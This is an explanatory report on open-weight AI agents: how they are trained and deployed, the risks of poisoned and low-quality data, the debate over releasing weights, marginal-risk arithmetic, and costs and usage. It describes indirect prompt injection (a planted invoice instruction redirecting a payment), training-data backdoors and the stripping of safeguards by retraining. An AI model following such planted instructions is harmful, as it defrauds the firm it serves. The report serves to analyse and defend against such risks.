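# Open-weight AI agents and ungoverned or low-quality data: benefits, harms and governance options

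## Open-weight agents and the data they learn from and act on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. An agent is a model connected to tools, and often to a memory, so that it can pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching a company's files, running code or sending a payment. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see or control how they are used, and whoever runs the model decides what further data goes into it. That data is often unchecked, and its source is sometimes unknown.

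### Weights, training and degrees of openness

The language models behind these agents take in text and produce more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's output depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the software multiplies and adds in a fixed order. A program sets these numbers during training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The program doesn't check whether the text is true, so a false claim that recurs in the text gains probability in the same way as a true one. Developers therefore have to deal with errors by choosing and filtering the text beforehand or by training the model further afterwards.

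*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes one such sequence for a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and Tsinghua University. Pre-training covered about 27 trillion tokens. A middle stage of roughly 1.5 trillion more added long documents and synthetic records of agents at work. The team then fine-tuned the model, training it further on new examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and tool use. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. After release, anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model further.

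Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pre-training and is hard for developers to remove later. They also explain that filtering text at the scale of pre-training is difficult because it is expensive, filters make mistakes, the web is in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. Developers may discover that a filter was bad only at the end of a long training run.

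Models differ in how much of this outsiders can access. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed provider. With an open-weight model, they get the weights, but the training data and code may stay secret. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much of their data, but not all.

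*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest test of openness. It draws a model's history as a graph in which each node is an artefact, such as a text corpus or a set of weights, and each arrow is a computation that turns some artefacts into others. For example, the pre-training arrow leads from a corpus to weights, and the fine-tuning arrow leads from those weights and a training set to new weights. A model is fully open only if every node and arrow upstream of it is public. So if a company fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original corpus is not public, the new model is not fully open, even if the company publishes everything it did.

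A developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back weights that others have copied. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of the problem.

### From a model to an agent

Lin and colleagues describe agents as "simply models using tools in loops". For example, a firm with twenty employees that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month might want an agent to handle them.

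The firm first downloads a model. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. Given an invoice, it can write out the amount and the due date, but it cannot open a mailbox or pay anyone. The firm fine-tunes it on five years of emails with suppliers so that it learns the firm's abbreviations and how staff settle disputes.

Next the firm connects the model to an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model a text containing the firm's instructions, the new invoice and a list of tools. If the model outputs a request for the supplier's record, the harness looks it up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next request may be for the matching purchase order, and the one after that for a payment. The loop continues until the task is complete or the harness stops it. Everything the model receives in one call is called its context.

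The tools determine what the agent can attempt. Permissions determine which requests the harness, or the bank, will carry out. For example, the firm might allow payments of up to 2,000 euros to known suppliers and send anything larger to a person. Software outside the weights enforces these limits. The harness also provides the agent's memory. Running a model does not change its weights, so nothing carries over from one task to the next unless the harness stores it. The firm's harness keeps a file of notes that the model writes ("Supplier 114 changed banks in March") and adds the relevant ones to the context of later tasks.

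A firm of this size would probably not run the largest models itself. The model card (the documentation released with a model) for *GLM-5.3*, a successor to GLM-5, gives its size as 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Models that fit on smaller hardware are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below. GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on the index in August.

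The firm could instead pay a host to run a large model, or download a derivative, a modified copy that someone else has published. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Anyone who uses a derivative relies on one more party's handling of the weights.

### Where data enters

Data reaches the invoice agent at three points. The first is training before release, in which the firm had no part. The second is learning after release, through fine-tuning on old emails and through the notes. The third is during a task, when the agent reads invoices, attachments, supplier records and web pages.

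A model's output depends on its weights and its context. Training and fine-tuning change the weights, while a note or an invoice that the agent reads changes only the context.

Where an error is stored matters most when it has to be repaired. The bookkeeper can delete a wrong line from the notes file. A misleading invoice drops out of the context when the task ends, although the payment it caused may be hard to recover. An error in the weights can't be deleted in the same way. The firm can discard its fine-tuned copy and go back to the model it downloaded, but if the error dates from pre-training, the firm can only train the model against it, put checks around the model or switch to another one.

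Material can also move from one point to another. The agent may write a note about an invoice it reads today, and that note then affects how it handles the same supplier next month. If the firm later fine-tunes the model again on its whole mailbox, the invoice becomes training data and influences the weights.

### Ungoverned, low-quality and poisoned data

Data is ungoverned when nobody records where it came from, checks its content or takes responsibility for its use. Low-quality data is wrong, outdated, biased, repetitive or otherwise unfit for the task, whether or not anyone governs it. Poisoned data is data that someone has planted to change what a model learns or does. These categories often overlap, but each problem can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

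A dataset can be very well documented and still be full of errors. The firm's supplier register might have a named owner and a log of every change while a fifth of its bank details are out of date. *GLM-5* describes a milder real case, in which the team had to correct misaligned metadata in code files from Software Heritage, a public archive that records where its source code comes from.

Data can be accurate but ungoverned. Suppose a contractor offers a firm ten thousand correctly labelled invoices from a download site. Nobody knows who compiled the set or whether the companies on the invoices agreed to its publication, and if the next batch is wrong, the firm has nobody to ask.

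A planted document can pass checks on both its source and its accuracy. For example, an attacker might send an invoice through a firm's official supplier portal, which logs the sender and the time. The amounts are correct, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay into a different account. Because the model receives the firm's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, it may follow the hidden instruction as though the firm had written it. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Text that an attacker plants in training data can instead give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase.

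The quality of training data also depends on how it is used. When the GLM-5 Team fine-tuned their model on records of agents at work, they kept the passages in which the agent had made mistakes but excluded them from the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model could learn how to recover from an error without learning to make it.

For the invoice agent, the possibilities look like this:

| Where data enters | Changes the weights? | Ungoverned | Low-quality | Poisoned |
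|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Yes | Web pages of unrecorded origin | Old tax rules that many sites repeat | Planted pages that teach a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning on old emails | Yes | A former employee's mailbox that nobody has reviewed | Threads in which staff approved the same invoice twice | Messages that an outsider sent in the hope that the firm would train on them |
| Stored notes | No | A note with no date or source | A supplier's old payment terms | A note that the agent wrote after reading a planted invoice |
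| Material read during a task | No | A price list from an unknown website | A bad scan that turns 1,000 into 7,000 | An invoice with hidden payment instructions |

Cleaning the emails would not fix every problem in the fine-tuning row. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the safeguards against harmful use that a model's developer had trained into it. The firm could weaken its model's safeguards in the same way, even with emails that are accurate, documented and free of any attack.

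### The leading models and what their developers disclose

The firm can inspect its own emails, notes and incoming documents. For training before release it depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, led the American open-weight models. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, when it shared first place among open models with Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only for organisations with more than 10 billion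 dollars in annual turnover that want to offer the model to others as a service.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, across hundreds of domains according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its launch post for the earlier model, *Kimi K3*, credits part of the progress to "refined training and data recipes". Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot released the weights, the code and its method of collecting data but not the datasets, so nobody else can reproduce the model from scratch. Moonshot did disclose that it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

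The *GLM-5.3* card has no section on training data. It states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training, and it refers readers to the February report on GLM-5. That report explains a fair amount about how Zhipu filtered its text, including the classifiers that pick out useful web pages. It also describes a set of about 10 million pairs of software problem reports and proposed code changes. It gives less detail about where the data came from, mostly listing types of source (web pages, books, papers, "major code hosting platforms"). Some of the mathematics and science problems came from outside annotation companies that the report does not name. Readers have no way to find out whether a given page was in the training text.

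None of this shows that the data is ungoverned. Zhipu and Moonshot may keep full internal records, and filtering is a form of checking. But an outsider cannot confirm this, so the invoice firm is in much the same position as if the records did not exist. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, state in their framework that the benefits of openness depend on how much a developer shares beyond the weights.

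These two companies are not unusual. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open source.

Some developers disclose more about their data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, names several of the public corpora used, including Nemotron-CC and FineWeb2, and states that the developer masks personal information in the text it collects itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists the pre-training data for a family of models in five groups, ranging from 159 gigabytes to 8.37 terabytes, alongside the training code and logs. These details help outsiders who suspect a planted page decide where to look for it.

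Even a complete list of training datasets does not identify the people who wrote the text. Lin and colleagues accept well-known corpora as starting points for a fully open model because tracing every passage to its author on the web would be impractical, though they concede that this is a judgement call.

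## The arguments for and against open release

Whether developers should publish their models' weights became a public dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and other organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models, replied that he had never advocated a ban. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety.

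Both camps have money at stake, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia, which signed the letter.

### The case for release

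Supporters conclude from four premises that developers should normally be free to publish.

1. Outside scrutiny finds flaws that the developer missed. Researchers who hold the weights can study a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same version, which they can't do once a company has retired a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept this but add that open weights do not guarantee that anyone will look. An outsider may notice that a model is biased, but to find out whether the bias came from the training text, they need the text. Repair is also slower. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while each holder of an open copy has to install the new version.

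2. Release spreads power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will refuse to do, for all its users. With open weights, a hospital or a regional language community can make different choices. The effect is weaker further up the supply chain. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars at early 2024 prices, and they doubt that open release does much about concentration among chip makers. Power may also spread to people who already have plenty of it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, claims that authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance.

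3. Defenders gain the same tools as attackers. The letter's signatories argue that security teams need models as capable as those their attackers use, so that they can find weaknesses and rehearse their response. But equal access helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn before an attacker does, and that varies with the type of attack.

4. Dependence on a few firms falls. A company that runs its own copy can keep working if the developer raises prices or shuts down. The signatories also describe a market with a handful of closed models as one with a few single points of failure. A popular open model can create a similar problem, though, because thousands of applications built on it may share its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to reduce this uniformity. Brookings makes a case for having both kinds of model, partly because providers of closed models have a strong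 incentive to keep improving them.

### The case against release

Opponents argue that developers should keep sufficiently dangerous models closed. They also rely on four premises.

1. Nobody can recall published weights. The letter's signatories concede this. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds a qualification in UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*: halting downloads can still slow the spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner.

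2. Users can remove the safeguards. Whoever holds the weights can retrain them, and can leave out any filter that the developer supplied as a separate program. Kapoor and colleagues reply that closed models have fallible safeguards too, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a tamperer to recover.

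3. Developers cannot see how people use the model. This is plainly true of a copy on a private computer, though many people use hosts, which know what models they run and could do some monitoring. Even on a closed service, it is hard to tell misuse from ordinary work, since a request to find a weakness in a program may come from the program's owner. The lack of monitoring is also one of the attractions of open weights. A clinic may choose a local model precisely because no outside company sees its patients' records.

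4. One person's harmful derivative can serve many others. Only the first person needs the skill to alter the model, and everyone else just downloads the result. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which limits who can misuse them. This gives less reassurance about smaller models. Platforms can take down derivatives made for an obviously harmful purpose, but not the copies that people have already saved.

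The four premises describe a loss of control, and they support keeping a model's weights closed only if combined with a further premise about how much harm that loss would add. All four would also be true of a model that could only translate recipes, which few people would want to keep closed. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

### Measuring the added harm

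Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what other available tools already pose. If a model accurately describes a dangerous virus but an encyclopaedia gives the same description, the model's answer adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step method around this idea, drawing on how computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst worried about fake invoices would apply it as follows.

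1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method, for example a small criminal group that emails false invoices to firms with about twenty staff.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals already send false invoices, and some firms pay them.
3. List the existing defences, such as email filters, bank checks and phone calls to suppliers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks whether the new model makes the fraud more common or more successful, given those defences. The comparison can be with present conditions or with a more restricted release, such as a closed version of the same model.
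5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Firms might change their payment rules, or use the same model to spot suspicious invoices.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including how quickly criminals will adopt the model and how its price will change.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Their own analysis of two cases shows that the method does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Their reason for the second judgement was that fine-tuned open models let people without special skills produce images of a specific person on an ordinary laptop.

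In their February 2024 judgement on software, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. An analyst today would have to recheck both assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that criminals attempt some attack 1,000 times a year and that 4% of attempts, or 40, succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model raises the success rate to 6%, or 60 attacks. The marginal risk is the 20 extra successes. Blaming the model for all 60 would make its effect look three times as large as it is, while pointing out only that 94% of attempts still fail would hide the 50% rise in successful attacks.

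The model might also make the attack cheap enough for more people to try. If attempts rise to 1,500, a 6% success rate produces 90 successes, and the marginal risk rises to 50. The higher success rate adds 20 successes among the original 1,000 attempts. The 500 new attempts would add another 20 even at the old rate, and the higher rate adds 10 more among them. An experiment that measured only success rates would miss the 30 successes that come from new attempts.

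Harm per attack can also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and severity, and notes that increases in these compound. If each successful attack in the example also did 10% more damage, the 90 successes would do as much harm as 99 at the original level of damage.

The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. Suppose attempts stay at 1,000 and criminals can already use a closed model with a 5.5% success rate. The open model then adds 20 successes over the older tools but only 5 over the closed model.

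### The shifting baseline

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10 successes per 1,000 attempts to what people can do with the tools already available, and five developers release models one after another.

| Stage | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added over the previous stage | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 4% | 40 | – | – |
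| First release | 5% | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Second release | 6% | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Third release | 7% | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth release | 8% | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Fifth release | 9% | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Every release passes, yet the number of successful attacks more than doubles. If the fifth model had come first, the regulator would have blocked it for adding 50 attacks. The rule limits how much each release can add, but not the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk.

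Developers already compare their models with a baseline that changes as new models are released. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the company's gpt-oss model with closed models and with open ones such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The researchers gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not intervene effectively after releasing the model. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later models.

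Defenders of the marginal approach have two good answers. The first is that a decision should depend on what it changes, and once four models are public, blocking the fifth prevents 10 successes but gives up all of that model's benefits. The second is that the table leaves out changes in defences. If firms improved their payment checks enough between releases to cancel each increase, the success rate would end at 4%, where it began. Kapoor and colleagues require analysts to consider such changes in the fifth step of their method.

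The first answer works better for a single developer than for a regulator. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that their own model made little difference, but a rule that bound all of them could have prevented the whole increase. A regulator could therefore compare each model with the tools available on a fixed starting date as well as with current tools. Counting closed models in the baseline creates another problem. A comparison made on release day doesn't account for the fact that a closed model's provider may later improve its safeguards or withdraw it, while the open model stays available.

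### Attack and defence

Whether defences keep up depends on the type of attack. An attacker needs only one usable weakness to break into a computer system, while the owner has to worry about all of them. But the owner has better access to the system, can search it with the same model and can repair the weaknesses found. Defenders may also get a head start. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Security teams that use the closed models during those months can find many weaknesses first, but an organisation that takes a year to install repairs would benefit little.

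Amodei expects defenders to fare worse in biology. He fears that capable models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made a similar argument, adding that one outbreak could spread worldwide before an effective response. Giving both sides the same model does not help defenders much if their delay comes from manufacturing and clinical trials.

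The attacker faces practical obstacles too, such as laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues point to two 2024 studies in which language models gave little advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. Models have improved since then, and in tests cited in the 2026 forum post, the best closed models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The argument about biology therefore depends on how much practical help a model gives rather than whether it knows the facts.

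Some people expect governments with far stronger closed models to catch anyone who misuses an open one. The forum post's author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which would be slow to set up and would sacrifice much of the freedom that supporters of open release want to protect. The author still regards open models as an important check on the power of large AI companies.

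### Does irreversibility justify caution by itself?

Because a developer can't undo a release, doubt may be a reason to wait. But waiting has drawbacks, and it helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime that could change the decision.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would prove seriously harmful if published, with a net loss of 400 units. Six months of further testing would delay the model's benefits, a loss of 6 units. If the tests would catch half of all harmful models, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10 units, which is more than the 6 lost through delay. If they would catch only a fifth, waiting avoids 4 units, which is less. Release is equally irreversible in both cases. Irreversibility is the reason to test before publication, but the case for delay also depends on the likely harm, the quality of the tests and the value of the benefits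 people go without while they wait.

The case for waiting is weaker if another developer publishes an equally capable model during the six months, because much of the harm will happen anyway and users will have built on a model that may have had less testing. Hedlin applies this argument to countries, warning that the United States will cede the open-weight ecosystem to China unless it develops safer open models of its own. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the downsides of withholding a model or show how to weigh benefits against risks.

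Keeping weights private also leaves some dangers in place. The software developer antirez, replying to Amodei, called open weights the mildest of the AI risks and predicted that the first serious accident would happen inside a leading laboratory, probably while it was testing a new model.

Staged release is one option between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy. Developers widen access step by step and watch how people use the model before publishing the weights. This lets them gather evidence while they can still decide not to publish. Staged access cannot show what people will do after they retrain the weights, unless the developer or an outside auditor tries retraining them before release.

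### The Belfer Center's terrorism scenarios

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what could have led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two scenarios labelled hypothetical. It does not report that such an attack has occurred.

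Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. He predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model. The prediction does not rank the two, so it gives no reason to think that open-weight models are the likelier source. It also has no bearing on how likely such an attack is.

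Scenarios are useful earlier in the analysis. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster none of them has thought of, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. A scenario can suggest a threat to investigate or reveal a missing defence, but how vivid or detailed it is does not indicate how probable it is.

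Terrorism specialists are more restrained about the effect of AI so far. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But Juelich (2026), another author of the pre-mortem, reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. Her report is evidence that terrorists are interested in AI, but it does not establish how much harm open weights add.

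### Questions that argument cannot settle

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that nobody can take back published weights and that open models widen access. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei wants tests before release to settle this. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

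Tests can provide some of the missing information, such as how much a model raises the success rate of a simulated attack and whether its safeguards survive retraining. Usage data can show who benefits. The number of attempted attacks is harder to estimate because it depends on people who have not yet decided to try, but in the worked example, the rise in attempts mattered as much as the rise in the success rate. Even with good estimates, deciding whether to release a model would require a value judgment, because there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of mass deaths against a steady benefit to millions of users.

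## Usage data, costs and surveys on the benefits

The benefits of open-weight models are difficult to measure directly, because researchers would need to know how a company using one would have managed without it. Most published figures measure something easier, such as downloads, prices or the number of software flaws a model finds.

### Three companies in a congressional report

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the investigation drew on documents, briefings and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), as well as classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

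Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Anysphere built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

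These figures show that large companies use the models in daily work, but they do not measure how well the models perform. Some of the 80,000 exchanges may have contained wrong answers, and none of the figures compares Airbnb's costs or error rate with those of a closed model. DoorDash's threshold implies total spending of at least $125,000, which is low enough that a company of its size could spend it on trials.

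In a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairs acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. This account of why companies adopt the models is more credible because the chairs oppose their adoption. The full title of the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairs' claim that use is widespread deserves more caution, because it makes their warning more urgent and because three companies that the investigators selected can't show how common such use is.

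### Downloads, traffic and surveys

Broader statistics have other weaknesses. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the House report puts the Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model repository at 41% over the preceding year. In a download count, a student's experiment counts the same as Airbnb's support system, and a host that serves thousands of customers counts only once. The 41% figure also covers only downloaded models, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's AI work open-weight models do.

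In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March. This is evidence that people use the freedom to modify a model, though many of the derivatives may be just compressed copies, as most of those listed for GLM-5.3 were.

Brookings notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms like Hugging Face, but American companies earn far more direct revenue from the use of their models. Revenue doesn't measure most of the value of a model that people can run without paying its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer.

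Traffic records come closer to measuring use. Chinese open models received nearly 30% of queries in some weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models, according to the newsletter Memorandum. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models to save money, and its records leave out companies that run their own copies. The newsletter also repeats an estimate by the investor Martin Casado that a US startup pitching with open-weight models has roughly an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. This estimate covers only startups that have already chosen open weights, not all US startups.

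Surveys of companies' AI use in general don't measure the benefits of open-weight models. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the think tank CFG cites AI adoption rates of 55% for European enterprises and 17% for small and medium-sized ones. CFG expects small open-weight models to help smaller firms catch up because the models are cheap to run. The figures show that smaller firms lag behind, but not whether cost is the reason or how many adopters use open weights.

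### Price per run and price per finished task

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models carry out simulated cyberattacks and compared their prices. AISI compared each open model with an earlier closed model that had similar results on short tasks.

| What the price covers | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price divided by open price |
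|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| A run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| A task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| A task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

A run of fixed length costs the same however much the model achieves. On one long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models, so the $1.19 run achieved less than the $85 run.

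The prices per task avoid this problem by including only tasks that both models solved every time, but this leaves out the tasks on which the cheaper model fails. Suppose an agent using a closed model costs $12.50 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while one using an open model costs $0.28 and succeeds 80% of the time. The open model saves $12.22 per task but fails on 15 more tasks in every 100, so it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than about $81 to fix. For the invoice firm, a wrongly filed receipt would cost less than that, but a payment to the wrong account could cost much more.

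AISI based its cost estimates on developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open models through other providers and notes that real computing costs may vary. The cost also depends on the kind of tokens an agent uses. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's prices per million tokens as $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for input the provider has already processed and $4.40 for output. A run of 100 million tokens would cost $140 if all of them were new input. If AISI used the same price list, its estimate of $46 means that most of the tokens were input that had already been processed. This is typical of agents, because the harness resends the growing context to the model at every step.

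Open weights are only part of the reason for these low prices. The House chairs attribute them partly to state support for Chinese developers, who are making heavy losses. They also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If prices are below cost, they may not last. Open weights give customers some protection against later price increases, because other hosts can offer the same model if its licence allows.

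### The cost of running a model yourself

A listed price is what a provider charges per token. A company that runs its own copy of a model pays for the hardware even when no one is using it.

GLM-5.2 shows why the two can differ so much. It has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token. Computation depends mainly on the 40 billion, while the hardware needs enough memory for all 753 billion. A provider can share that memory among many customers' requests, but a small firm that runs the model only for itself needs just as much memory and leaves it idle most of the day.

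Suppose the invoice firm's agent handles 300 invoices a month and uses 100,000 tokens on each, or 30 million in all. If 80% of the tokens are repeated input, 15% are new input and 5% are output, GLM-5.2 would cost about $19 a month at the listed prices.

The firm could instead buy hardware for a model that is cheaper to run. The developer jyn (2026) estimates in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that running GLM-5.3-Flash locally takes $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment. A $10,000 machine that lasts three years costs about $278 a month before electricity, repairs and staff time. The firm would have to process around 4,350 invoices a month before the machine cost less than the hosted service. Even this comparison favours self-hosting, because the hosted price is for a larger model.

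Larger companies can keep their machines busy. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 4,000 tokens, that task alone would use a billion tokens a day. But larger companies also need software and people to run the model. CFG points out that open-weight models lack the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance arrangements that closed providers supply, and that Europe is short of engineers who could build them. A small firm therefore usually needs a reason other than price to host its own model.

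### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

One such reason is independence from suppliers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

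Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and customers regained access the next day, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

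The episode is strong evidence that customers can lose a closed model within hours, even when its supplier wants to keep serving them. An agent built on Fable 5 would have stopped working on a Friday evening. The same order could not have disabled a model a customer had already downloaded.

The interruption is weaker evidence that customers would have been better off with open weights. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the order, scored 51. For customers who could switch quickly, the best replacement on that measure was another closed model from the same supplier. A downloaded model would have been more valuable if the order had covered everything Anthropic sold. The news accounts do not give a figure for what the interruption cost customers.

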